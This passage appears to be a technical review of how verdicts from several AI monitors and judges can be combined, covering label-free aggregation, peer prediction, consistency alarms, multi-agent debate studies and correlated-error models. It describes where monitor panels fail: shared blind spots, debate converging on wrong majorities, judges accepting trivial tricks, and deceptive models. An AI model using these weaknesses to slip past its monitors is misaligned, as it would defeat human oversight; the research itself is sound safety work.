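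Before choosing a rule, an operator would need to know whether discounting helps or harms the panel. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that require no labels. One was how often the largest group's most common answer matched that of the other agents, and the other was how often discounting changed the majority's verdict. Neither distinguished the panels that discounting helped from those it harmed. Across all the benchmarks, they ranked a helped panel above a harmed one 53% and 51% of the time, respectively, where guessing would give 50%. Overall agreement is no better a guide, because it was almost the same on MMLU, where discounting helped, as on TruthfulQA, where it didn't.

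*The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026), which concerns the benchmarks that companies use to decide whether to release a model, explains that one cannot estimate the tests' error rates, or the correlation between their errors, from unlabelled scores without further assumptions. Tests that err independently will still produce correlated scores if some of the models are better than others. Isolating the correlation between errors therefore requires labels that separate the acceptable models from the unacceptable ones.

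### What twenty labels can do

A small number of labels changes the comparison. When Berti-Equille used 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent, that agent was more accurate than every aggregation rule on MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA. On MMLU it was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for discounting by base model, and an agent picked with only five labels was already ahead. On SciQ almost every agent was right, so the choice made little difference.

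Other uses of the labels helped much less. Tuning the agreement threshold on ten labelled questions gave 66.9% on MMLU, less than the 71.3% from a threshold set without labels. Fixing the known answers inside the loop hardly affected the remaining questions, even when a fifth of the answers were known.

Twenty labels are enough because these agents differ so much in accuracy. For an agent that is 80% accurate, a score on 20 questions has a standard error of about nine points. That is too large to distinguish the four Qwen agents from one another, but small enough to distinguish them easily from the Llama agents. Such a test would be of little use for a panel of equally good monitors.

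The same number of labels would also be less informative for an agent's logs. If 8% of actions are harmful, 20 randomly chosen logs will contain one or two harmful ones, which is too few to estimate how often a monitor misses harm. The operator would have to seek out or invent harmful examples, as Anthropic did. All of Berti-Equille's agents were small open models answering multiple-choice questions, so the number 20 is specific to that setting.

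### Scoring monitors by how well they predict one another

Peer prediction uses a different relation between sources, which Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate with a puzzle in slides on their work. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? Most people answer three, the ratio of the radii, but the answer is four, because going around the large circle adds a turn. Someone who knows this can also guess that others will say three, while someone who believes the answer is three has no reason to expect anyone to say four. Better-informed people can therefore be identified because they predict others' answers more accurately than others predict theirs.

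In the version for language models, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the sources only answer the question. A separate model, the "expert", predicts another source's answer before and after reading the first source's answer. The score of source s is

score(s) = Σ [ log P(answer of t, given answer of s) − log P(answer of t) ], over all other sources t

If s's answer raises the expert's probability for what t said from 50% to 80%, s gains log(1.6) = 0.47. If it lowers the probability to 20%, s loses 0.92. With several experts, the program adds up their scores.

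The method is designed to reward honesty, which the Dawid–Skene loop is not. Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem that if all the sources and experts share the same prior, honest answers form an equilibrium. No source can then expect to gain by lying while the rest are honest, and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They also prove an approximate version for differing priors, which requires a large pool of sources and experts drawn from the same population.

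The experiments on deception are encouraging. Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made untruthful, using peer-prediction scores as the reward. This restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size.

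Peer prediction does not solve the problem of shared errors. In the earlier example of the accurate monitor A and the two weak copies, B and C, suppose that each monitor flags half of all logs, that the copies agree with A on 60% of the logs A flags and 60% of those it does not, and that the expert knows these rates. The expert can then predict C's report with certainty from B's, which earns B a score of log 2 ≈ 0.69. A's report helps the expert much less in predicting either copy's report, and earns only about 0.02. A is the only monitor that is always right, but it gets by far the lowest score because the score measures information about the other reports, which need not be information about the truth. Qiu and colleagues list deliberate collusion among sources as an unsolved problem, but copies can get the same advantage without colluding.

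### What disagreement can prove

Disagreement can sometimes prove that at least one monitor is unreliable, without assuming that the monitors' errors are independent. If two monitors give different verdicts on a log, they cannot both be right. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, extends this to whole sets of items. A program lists every possible combination of counts for the correct labels and checks whether all the monitors could meet a required standard under any of them.

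Suppose two monitors read ten logs, and each is supposed to be right on more than half of the harmful logs and more than half of the harmless ones. X flags only two logs, so if it meets this standard, at most three logs are harmful. Y passes only one log, so if it meets the standard, at most one log is harmless. Both can't meet it, because that would allow at most four logs and there are ten. At least one monitor must therefore fall below the standard, whatever the right answers are.

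Corrada-Emmanuel applies the method to 25 comparisons between AI answers. GPT-4 and the researchers who built the test each judged whether the first answer was better, the second was better or the two were tied. The program proved from the totals alone that the two judges could not both be more than 46% right on all three kinds of comparison. One judge was right on just 14% of the ties when measured against other human experts, so the proof detected a failure but greatly understated how bad it was.

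In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), three language models grade a fourth model's arithmetic. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo disagreed so much that at least one of them had to be below the required standard. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) emphasises that such an alarm has no false positives, as long as the items have correct answers. This holds even when the judges' errors are correlated, because the program checks every possible combination of right and wrong verdicts. But the alarm does not identify the faulty judge, and comparing only totals can miss large disagreements. Two judges might each flag half of the logs but never the same one, which comparing their verdicts log by log would reveal.

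Judges that agree on a wrong answer never trigger the alarm, because they would all be correct under an answer key that matched their verdicts. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests adding any proposed answer key as one more judge. The alarm goes off if the key contradicts the other judges often enough, but someone still has to find out whether the key or the judges are wrong.

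## Does written discussion among language models improve their judgement?

Monitors that exchange written reasons can point one another to facts that a probability leaves out. Researchers call this kind of exchange "multi-agent debate" and have studied it mostly with exam questions. The debaters are usually copies of one model, and researchers don't assign them opposing sides.

### The standard protocol

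The usual procedure goes back to a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, use it in this form:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. A program gives each model the question again, with its own last response and the other models' responses, including their reasoning. The prompt tells the model to use these opinions "as additional advice" and revise its answer.
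3. All the models revise at the same time, and step 2 repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program takes a majority vote of the final answers.

Du and colleagues reported that debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning. But debate would have two advantages over a single model even without discussion, because the final vote draws on several answers and every model gets extra attempts at the question. To find out what the discussion adds, researchers need to compare debate with a vote on the first answers, and with models that revise equally often without reading one another's answers.

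### What a plain vote achieves

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with voting. They ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. In the discussions, either every model read all the others' answers, each read only some of them, or one central model read them all and wrote the revised answer. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

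| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate raised Llama's accuracy by eight points, but a vote without discussion raised it by ten. Extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy. When every Qwen model read what all the others wrote, accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

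The averages overstate the case against debate, at least for Qwen. Qwen's vote leads entirely because of 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote was right 99% of the time and the best form of debate averaged 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods score about 73%. Llama's vote stays about two points ahead even without the arithmetic. Results for larger models are similar. After debate, three copies of GPT-4 scored within two points of their own first vote on all four benchmarks that Choi and colleagues tried.

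Earlier studies found that debate beat voting, perhaps partly because of how they extracted the answers. A program has to find each final answer in free text, and it can mark a correct response wrong because it looks in the wrong place. Debate gives models a second attempt, which may simply have made their answers easier to find. Choi and colleagues scored debate and voting on 300 school mathematics problems, using both an older extraction program and their own, which relies on a fixed format for the final answer. Debate led by 75.3% to 67.0% with the older program, but voting led by 94.0% to 88.7% with the fixed format.

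### Why an agent's average belief may not change

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a tally for every possible answer, and gives an answer with probability equal to its share of the total. After reading a round of answers, including its own, the agent adds one to the tally for each. (In statistical terms, the tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

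Let S be the agent's total tally and p the right answer's share of it. If the agent reads n answers and c of them are right, then

new p = (Sp + c) / (S + n)

If all the agents have the same p, the expected number of right answers is np, so

expected new p = (Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present value. The belief can still move in any single debate. Suppose three agents each start with a tally of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so p is 60%. One round can go in four ways:

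| Right answers in the round | Probability | Each agent's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |

The new beliefs average 60%, as the formula requires, but the panel's verdict gets slightly worse. A vote on the three first answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after this round, because the agents' beliefs now rise and fall together. If discussion went on until all three always gave the same answer, the vote would be right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore lose the advantage of having several agents even when each stays as accurate as before.

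The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of everyone it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but three agents in a line don't, because the middle one reads more answers than the others and their beliefs soon differ. If unequal agents all read one another and have equal total tallies, their pooled belief still follows a martingale, although each agent's own belief may not.

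A more important assumption is that agents count answers and learn nothing from the arguments. An identical copy's answer is then only another random draw from beliefs the agent already has. The agent still adds each answer to its tally, which grows from 5 to 8 in the example. Later answers therefore change its belief less, and it settles on whatever belief the early rounds happened to produce.

Choi and colleagues describe the agents' measured accuracy as essentially flat from round to round. This is true for Qwen on four benchmarks, where its average accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less between the first round and the fifth. But its accuracy fell by more than four points on arithmetic and school mathematics, and from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A martingale doesn't explain these declines.

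The theory suggests that debate needs something to bias it towards correct answers. In one experiment, a program with access to the answer key froze an agent's answer as soon as it was right, and accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%. A real system would have no answer key, so a more practical version makes an agent adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This version reached 76.3% at best, which is better than ordinary debate but slightly worse than a plain majority vote.

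### Training models to criticise

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, accept the martingale result but add a term for what an agent learns by examining the arguments. After each round, the agent adds a fixed total weight m to its tallies according to its own critique of what it has read, and a weight w for each answer it saw. Under the same condition on the agents' beliefs,

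expected new p = p + δ / (S + m + wn)

where δ is the weight that the critique is expected to give the right answer, minus mp. If the critique only repeats the agent's existing beliefs, δ is zero and the martingale returns.

The three agents again start with a 60% belief, and each critique adds a weight of 2. If 80% of that weight goes to the right answer, δ is 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4, and the expected belief rises by 0.4/10, to 64%. If a persuasive mistake attracts most of the weight and the right answer gets only 40%, the expected belief falls to 56%. The gains also shrink because each critique is added to a larger tally. With δ held at 0.4, the next two rounds add 2.7 and 2.0 points. The agents also read increasingly similar text, which makes their errors more correlated and the final vote less useful. Liu and colleagues offer this as the reason debates often improve for a round or two and then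 decline.

Their training method is designed to make δ positive. The model first writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem. A program picks two of them and shows them to the model as its own solution and another agent's. In the more successful version, one has the most common answer and the other has the second most common. In a second stage, the model has to find where the two solutions conflict, work out which steps are wrong, and answer again. Training rewards correct final answers in both stages. The comparison models had the same mathematics training without the second stage.

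The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems, for five copies of each model and one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: first vote | Ordinary training: after debate | Debate training: first vote | Debate training: after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

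Debate added almost nothing to the vote without the special training, as Choi and colleagues would predict, but added up to 4.9 points with it. The trained 4-billion-parameter model changed wrong answers to right ones more often on all four tests, and right answers to wrong ones less often on three. Liu and colleagues couldn't measure δ directly, but an AI judge also rated this model's critiques higher, at 3.7 out of 9 compared with 3.2.

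Debate uses twice as many responses as the vote in this table, since every model answers twice. The results for other panel sizes allow a rough comparison at similar numbers of responses. Three trained copies of the 4-billion model that debate once produce six responses and score 54.4%, while five that only vote score 54.2%. With the 3-billion model, the same debate scores 35.1% and a vote of seven scores 35.3%. For the largest model, debate averaged 61.6%, while a vote averaged 65.0% using 32 answers per problem on three of the tests and four per problem on the other. The training seems to make discussion more productive, but these results don't show that discussion is a better use of computing power than more votes.

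Choi and colleagues' result depends on arguments being uninformative on average, while Liu and colleagues' depends on arguments favouring the truth. Neither assumption is likely to hold for every task. In mathematics, a model that couldn't find a proof may still spot the faulty line in one, and a program can check the final answer to supply the training reward. It is harder to tell from an argument whether a deletion went beyond what the user wanted. When Liu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained models on common sense, medicine and human preferences, debate added only 0.2 to 0.5 points on average.

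### More agreement, including on wrong answers

Neither study provides much evidence about how debate affects the debaters' independence. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Who Convinced Whom?* and included the missing control, a "reflection" condition in which each model revises its answer with the same prompt and number of rounds as in the debate, but without seeing the other models' responses.

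The paper uses 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political judgement, and safety, such as whether to answer a request or refuse it. Of these, 1,700 have reference answers. The other 700 can be used only to measure whether a model changes its position. Claude Opus 5 wrote 610 of the questions, including 110 with reference answers, and the paper mentions no independent human check of those. Three copies of a model debated each question for three rounds.

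Batra and colleagues allowed responses of up to 2,048 tokens. Choi and colleagues had allowed 512, and at that length Qwen3.5-9B was cut off before its final answer in 28% to 50% of responses. These cut-offs may explain some of the harm that debate seemed to do in the earlier arithmetic test. They can also make debate look better. In the new experiment, unreadable answers were most common before the debate began, so counting them as errors would have shown a gain from debate of about three points. The main comparisons exclude unreadable answers and questions with numeric answers.

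| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
| A 2–1 split that became unanimous ended with the initial majority's answer | 76% | 73% | 83% |

Llama's overall accuracy gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Debate raised its accuracy on safety questions from 73.9% to 78.1% but lowered it on knowledge questions from 75.7% to 71.6%.

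For every model, the copies were more likely to agree on a wrong answer after debate than under reflection. For Llama, this happened on 11.8% of questions under reflection and 19.2% after debate. The increase would matter to anyone who sends disagreements between monitors to a human reviewer. After debate, Qwen's majority was wrong on 10.8% of questions, and on 9.8% all three copies gave the same wrong answer. A reviewer who saw only the disagreements would have seen only about one in eleven of the majority's errors.

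Most of the new agreement came from the minority switching to the majority's answer. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen copies all ended up agreeing with it 76% of the time after debate and 54% after reflection. For Llama, the figures were 76% and 43%. According to Choi and colleagues, Estornell and Liu found in 2024 that debates often converge on the majority's opinion even when it is a common misconception.

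Batra and colleagues also ran twelve-round debates on 600 of the questions and calculated the effective number of votes for those where the first answers differed. Depending on the model, three debaters were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent votes, while three copies that only reflected were worth between 1.70 and 2.10. The corresponding correlations were 0.90 to 0.97 for debate and 0.21 to 0.38 for reflection.

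Selecting questions on which the copies initially disagreed makes them look more independent than they generally are. Over all questions with reference answers, the copies were worth only 1.27 to 1.62 independent votes after three rounds of reflection, compared with 1.07 for all three models after debate. Debate removes most of the little independence that copies of one model have.

The long debates also settled early. By the twelfth round, 94% to 99% of the groups that had started out divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. Among the Qwen groups, 90% made no further changes after the first round. Between the sixth round and the eleventh, debaters wrote about eight million tokens while the results changed by half a point. On the divided questions with reference answers, Qwen's debaters finished unanimously wrong 40% of the time, compared with 21% for its reflecting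 copies, but each figure is based on only about 45 groups.

### What changes a model's mind

Debate transcripts usually show a model weighing the arguments before it changes its answer. To find out when the change happens, Batra and colleagues took responses in which a model had switched answers, removed everything it had written that round, and made it answer immediately after reading the prompt. In debates, Qwen already gave the answer it had switched to 65.4% of the time, Llama 52.4% and Gemma 48.5%. Under reflection, the figures were 22.3%, 35.4% and 12.6%.

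So in many cases, the model settled on its revision while reading the other responses, before it wrote out any reasoning. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because a debater is shown a rival answer, while a reflecting model has to find one itself. An early decision can still be a good one, since a model can process an argument while reading it. But a person auditing the discussion can't assume that the written reasons produced the verdict.

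The models responded to arguments as well as to answers. In one experiment, Batra and colleagues showed Qwen either the final answers of the models that disagreed with it or their reasoning with the final answers removed. The answers alone multiplied Qwen's odds of switching to the other side, rather than keeping its old answer, by about 1.8, and the reasoning alone multiplied them by about 3.7. This counts against a model of debate in which agents only tally answers. It doesn't show that δ is positive, because the experiment measured how much the text swayed Qwen, not whether it made Qwen more accurate.

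The label on a response also mattered. When the program relabelled another model's response as the reader's own earlier opinion, without changing its wording, the odds shifted towards that response by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen, 3.0 for Llama and 3.7 for Gemma. Moving the response to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect.

In a further test, the prompt described the other agent as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds of adopting the agent's answer by 1.7 for Qwen, 2.4 for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma. Changing the status had much less effect, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. Telling monitors about one another's past accuracy might therefore give the more accurate ones more influence. But the records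 in this test were only statements in a prompt, and a false record would presumably have the same effect as a true one.

### Discussion among judges

A monitor judges someone else's output, which may be easier or harder than answering a question. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, of up to 14 billion parameters, as judges. For most of the study, a judge saw a question, the reference answer and another model's solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct. Each arrangement involved 64,824 verdicts on mathematics, science and general reasoning.

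The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Laddha and colleagues formed every possible jury of three from the five best judges. The best jury scored 89.61%, an improvement of about 40 verdicts in 64,824, which is well within the margin of error. The other nine juries scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The strongest judges made mostly the same mistakes, so voting could correct few of them.

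Debate did worse than a single model judging alone. Three judges gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. If they still disagreed at the end, the majority decided. The best debate used three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness and scored 87.04%, whereas one copy reasoning alone scored 87.81%. A debate among three copies of Phi-4-mini scored 0.7 points lower than one copy alone. The best debate between different models scored 84.52%, 3.3 points below its strongest member.

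Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong judge can persuade one that was right. Another possible reason is that more reasoning often made these judges less accurate even when they worked alone. Phi-4 was right 89.55% of the time when it had to answer in ten tokens or fewer, and 87.17% when it could reason at length. Most judges did better on mathematics when they answered briefly and better on general reasoning when they answered at length.

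Longer reasoning also made some judges more sensitive to instructions. Laddha and colleagues added instructions to be strict, to be lenient, or to focus on qualities such as safety or logic. With quick verdicts, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about one percentage point across six such instructions. When it reasoned first, the range was nearly twelve points, and the instruction to be strict lowered accuracy the most, from 87.6% to 75.7%. A prompt shared by all the monitors could bias them all, and discussion would add more text that the bias could affect.

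These judges were given the reference answer, which a monitor of a live agent would not have. Their task was largely to compare two answers, so arguments helped less than they might when nobody knows the right verdict. Laddha and colleagues note that *ChatEval*, a debate system from 2024, did improve the grading of open-ended text.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

The quiz experiment by Sakib and Das produced one of the largest reported gains from reading another model's reasoning. On cybersecurity questions, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 60.3% to 93.1% after it read Gemma-2's reasoning. Phi-3 corrected 20 wrong answers and changed one right answer to a wrong one. Gemma-2's accuracy rose from 87.9% to 93.1% after it read Phi-3's reasoning.

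The percentages imply that there were only 58 questions. Phi-3's correct answers rose by 19, from 35 to 54, but copying could explain most of that gain. Gemma-2 had 51 right at the start, so Phi-3 would have gained 16 by copying it every time. The other three are better evidence that discussion helped, because both models finished above Gemma-2's starting score. But three questions are very few, and there was no control in which a model answered again without reading another model's answer.

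On networking questions, Phi-3 improved from 83.7% to 91.8%, while Gemma-2 fell from 90.8% to 89.8%, a net loss of one question out of 98. Both models gained a little on machine learning, where their first answers were already good. Reading a partner's reasoning helped most when the reader was much weaker than the partner. An operator who knows which monitor is weaker can also stop using it or give it less weight.

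### Where discussion can help

The better results involve mathematics, where a reader can often check an argument line by line. Liu and colleagues obtained their gains by training models to do this. Batra and colleagues found that Qwen's improvement over the first vote was concentrated in advanced academic and mathematical questions, where it reached 15 points. That figure is hard to reconcile with a gain of only 1.1 points across all the knowledge questions in the main comparison, so unreadable first answers may have inflated it. On most other kinds of question, debate made no difference or lowered accuracy. The tendency to unite behind a wrong majority increased most, by 31 points, on scenarios that test whether a model will behave deceptively.

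Models with different expertise might also have useful information to exchange in a debate. Choi and colleagues tested this on medical questions by instructing copies of Qwen to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. Debate scored 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On school mathematics, where the roles included a lawyer and an economist, the vote stayed well ahead. This is a weak test, because a role in a prompt doesn't give a model any knowledge that its copies lack.

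Stronger models may be better at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones, but these experiments can't show whether they are. The most capable models tested were GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-32B, both much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Batra and colleagues warn that their results come from models of 8 to 10 billion parameters.

All these debates also gave every model the same question and material, so they provide little evidence about monitors that read different records. The two monitors in the database example, for instance, could settle the question by telling each other what they had read.

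## How can estimates be combined when errors are known to be correlated?

When monitors are known to share errors, some methods of combining their estimates need only the estimates themselves. Others need labels, a model of how the errors are related, or control over what the monitors exchange. Every method leaves some kind of shared error undetected.

### Weights that add up to one

If nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated, a cautious rule is to take a weighted average of the log-odds:

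combined log-odds = Σ w(i) × log-odds of monitor i, with the weights adding up to 1

Multiplying the odds gives every monitor a weight of 1. If the weights add up to 1 instead, the whole panel counts only as much as a single monitor, and the combined estimate is never more extreme than the most extreme report.

In the example of three monitors with a shared blind spot, each "safe" report on its own leaves a 17.3% chance of harm, so the weighted average is also 17.3%. The correct figure is 11.8%. The cautious weighted average is therefore 5.5 points too high, while multiplication gives 0.9%, which is too low by a factor of 13.

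The rule also prevents two kinds of double counting. If every monitor's estimate includes the same prior, the average counts that prior once, so nobody has to divide it out. If monitors that already agree pool their estimates again, the result doesn't change, so repeated exchange can't keep raising the confidence of their estimates.

Averaging estimates with equal weights loses evidence if their errors are in fact independent. A and B put the probability that the branch deletion was harmful at 80% and 75%. Their average is 77.6%, but the right answer under independence is 92.3%. Adding C's 33% lowers the average to 64.5%, while the right answer under independence becomes 85.7%. Milder forms of discounting lose less. When Berti-Equille simulated 13 independent agents, discounting those that often agreed lowered accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.3%.

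Engineers apply the same idea to sensors in a method called covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997. Each sensor reports an estimate and its variance, and the method averages the inverses of the variances with weights that add up to 1. Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle with a variance of 1 from north to south and 9 from east to west, and another has these variances reversed. With equal weights, the inverse variance in each direction is (1 + 1/9)/2 = 5/9, so the combined variance is 1.8. If the sensors' errors were independent, the combined variance could be as low as 0.9, but 1.8 doesn't understate the error whatever the correlation, provided that neither sensor understates its own variance. It is also much lower than the variance of 9 that each sensor has in its weak direction, so combining estimates cautiously can still improve accuracy a lot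 when sensors, or monitors, are good at different things.

This guarantee does not carry over to yes-or-no claims. A flags 80% of harmful logs and B flags 60%, so they must both flag at least 40% of the same harmful logs. Each flags 20% of harmless logs, so they could both flag the same 20%. In that worst case, flags from both monitors have a likelihood ratio of only 2, which gives a 66.7% chance of harm, less than either monitor reported. The same problem appears in the blind-spot example, where the correct chance of harm is 19.5% when ten monitors all report "safe", but the cautious rule gives 17.3%.

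The rule also does not identify the blind spot. If a fourth monitor without the blind spot flags the item, equal weights give a 35% chance of harm, but the correct figure is 54.6%. Counting the first three monitors as one vote, as Berti-Equille's dependence groups would, gives 65%, but a designer has to know which monitors to group. If every monitor on the panel shares the blind spot, the combined estimate will contain the error whatever the weights.

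### Modelling how votes depend on one another

Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the dependence with Ising models, which physicists first used for magnets whose atoms influence one another. Let J(j) be 1 if judge j says "yes" and 0 if it says "no". For each true answer, the model assigns a set of votes the probability

P(votes, given the answer) ∝ exp[ Σ h(j) J(j) + Σ W(j, k) J(j) J(k) ]

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges. The number h(j) sets how readily judge j says "yes". W(j, k) is positive if judges j and k tend to say "yes" together, negative if they tend not to, and zero if neither affects the other. Bayes' rule then gives

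log-odds of "yes" = constant + Σ a(j) J(j) + Σ b(j, k) J(j) J(k)

Here a(j) is h(j) when the answer is "yes" minus h(j) when the answer is "no", and b(j, k) is the same difference for W(j, k).

If the judges depend on one another in the same way whatever the correct answer is, every b is zero and the best rule is still a weighted vote, though the right weights may differ from those for independent judges. If the dependence changes with the correct answer, the best rule has to take pairs of votes into account.

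In the earlier example, the same harmless features set off monitors A and B, so that both flag 10% of harmless logs. With even prior odds, the odds of harm are 0.114 if neither monitor flags. A flag from A alone multiplies these odds by 28, and a flag from B alone multiplies them by 10.5. Applying both factors would give odds of 33.6, but the correct odds after two flags are 4.8. The rule therefore needs a pair term that divides the odds by 7 when both monitors flag. Adjusting the weights on the separate votes cannot replace this term.

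The case where assuming independence turns 3.8% into 96.8% doesn't need pair terms, because its three judges depend on one another in the same way whichever answer is correct. The reversal comes from judge 2's weight. Taken alone, a "yes" from judge 2 multiplies the odds of "yes" by almost 14. But judge 2 seldom says "yes" unless the other two say "no", and those two both say "no" mostly when the answer is "yes". So judge 2's vote is informative mainly as a sign of how the others voted. Once their votes are known, a "yes" from judge 2 divides the odds of "yes" by about 8. The example is extreme, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong more often than right.

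A rule that assumes judges err independently can keep failing as the panel grows, even if every judge does better than guessing. In a simplified example of the kind covered by a theorem of Balasubramanian and colleagues, about 30% of a very large panel flags any given harmless action. On harmful actions the judges tend to be right or wrong together, so 93% flag in 85% of cases and only 7% flag in the other 15%. A rule that assumes independence treats 7% as strong evidence of safety, so it misses 15% of harmful actions however large the panel is. A rule that accounts for the correlation classes these actions as harmful, because 7% is too few for a harmless action, and it becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

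In practice, a program has to estimate all these numbers from the votes. Balasubramanian and colleagues do this without labels, using a version of Dawid and Skene's loop. They tested it with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and two Llama 4 models. The program learned from 2,500 sets of votes on relevance, 3,000 on toxicity and 1,000 on news summaries.

| Rule | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
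|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80% | 69% | 60% |
| Weighted vote, assuming independence | 82% | 72% | 61% |
| Ising model, same dependence for both answers | 88% | 77% | 64% |
| Ising model, dependence varies with the answer | 90% | 79% | 68% |

These are among the largest gains any aggregation rule has shown on real judges without labels. But the comparison leaves out the best single judge, which beat the majority vote on three of Kohli's four tests. Besides the prior, the fullest model has 42 parameters to estimate for six judges and 90 for nine, so it needs a long record of votes. The original Ising method isn't defined for multiple-choice questions. Berti-Equille tried an approximate version on them and found no gain over a majority vote on MMLU (62.0% against 62.4%).

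A model that represents only pairwise dependence can also miss errors that many judges share. The two panels of three had identical pairwise correlations, although one panel's shared errors involved all three judges and the other's involved only two at a time. An Ising model fitted to either panel would therefore be the same, even with labels, but the first panel's majority was right 92% of the time and the second's 76%. Balasubramanian and colleagues note that a strong hidden factor creates this kind of higher-order dependence, which pair terms describe only approximately.

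### Separating quality from a shared bias

*CARE* models the shared causes, or confounders, directly. Length and a confident style are examples, since both can sway several judges at once. The program works in three steps:

1. It calculates how the judges' scores vary together. From this it separates direct links between particular judges from broad patterns that hidden factors produce across many judges.
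2. It extracts the hidden factors and measures how strongly each one is linked to each judge.
3. It decides which factor is quality, and uses that factor to weight the scores.

The scores alone are not enough for the third step. The program relies on the assumption that quality affects the judges' scores more than any other factor. If length affects the scores more than quality does, the program will rank the answers by length. A small set of human-rated answers can guard against this mistake, and the paper suggests using one when the assumption is doubtful.

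The theory for the simpler version, CARE-SVD, has a stricter requirement. The pattern of links between a confounder and the judges must be orthogonal, or nearly so, to the pattern for quality. For example, if better answers raise every judge's score, longer answers must raise some judges' scores and lower others'. If all the judges favoured length equally, that preference would have the same pattern as quality and the program could not separate the two, although this is the kind of shared error a panel most needs to remove. The other version, CARE-Tensor, finds three groups of judges that are roughly independent once the hidden factors are fixed, and uses statistics on triples of scores, which contain more information. It still cannot identify with certainty which hidden state means "good".

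In the reported results, CARE-SVD nonetheless had the lowest error on all six tests that used numerical scores, with 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The headline figure, an error 26.8% lower than a majority vote's, comes from a test on which a plain average was already much better than the vote. On that test, CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than the plain average's. Across the six tests, it was 5% to 33% lower.

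On six tests with two possible answers, CARE-Tensor beat a majority vote every time, while CARE-SVD did worse than the vote on three. The test closest to monitoring was to pick the safer of two responses. CARE-Tensor scored 73.1% on it, compared with 69.8% for the majority vote and 73.5% for MACE, an older method that looks for unreliable judges.

CARE-Tensor also helped against a weakness that many judges share, which is accepting a worthless answer that consists of a punctuation mark or a phrase such as "Thought process:". A majority vote accepted such answers between 44% and 67% of the time, depending on which of six tricks was used. CARE-Tensor accepted none for two of the tricks and between 37% and 50% for the other four.

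CARE-SVD did less well in Berti-Equille's outside test. The published program needs to invert a matrix of the correlations between judges, which is impossible when two agents give identical answers. It failed on 341 of 520 attempts on MMLU and on every attempt on the other three benchmarks, and fell back on a majority vote each time. After a small repair, it ran and scored 58.0% on MMLU, against 62.4% for the vote. On the other benchmarks it scored between one point below and three points above the vote, with no statistically significant difference. Berti-Equille had to turn each multiple-choice question into several yes-or-no items, which may not suit the method, but a method for correlated judges ought to handle agents that give identical answers.

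A judge's preference may be correctly identified and still not be a bias, because people may share it. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) corrects a judge's preference for longer text and then ranks the candidates. The correction helped on a test whose human labels didn't reward length. On *SummEval*, a set of machine-written summaries, length had a correlation of 0.79 with the scores that people gave, and after the correction the ranking recovered 43% of the best summaries instead of 52%, over 20 articles. The judge's scores look much the same in both situations, so a designer needs outside information about what people value to decide whether to correct them.

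### Admitting only new evidence

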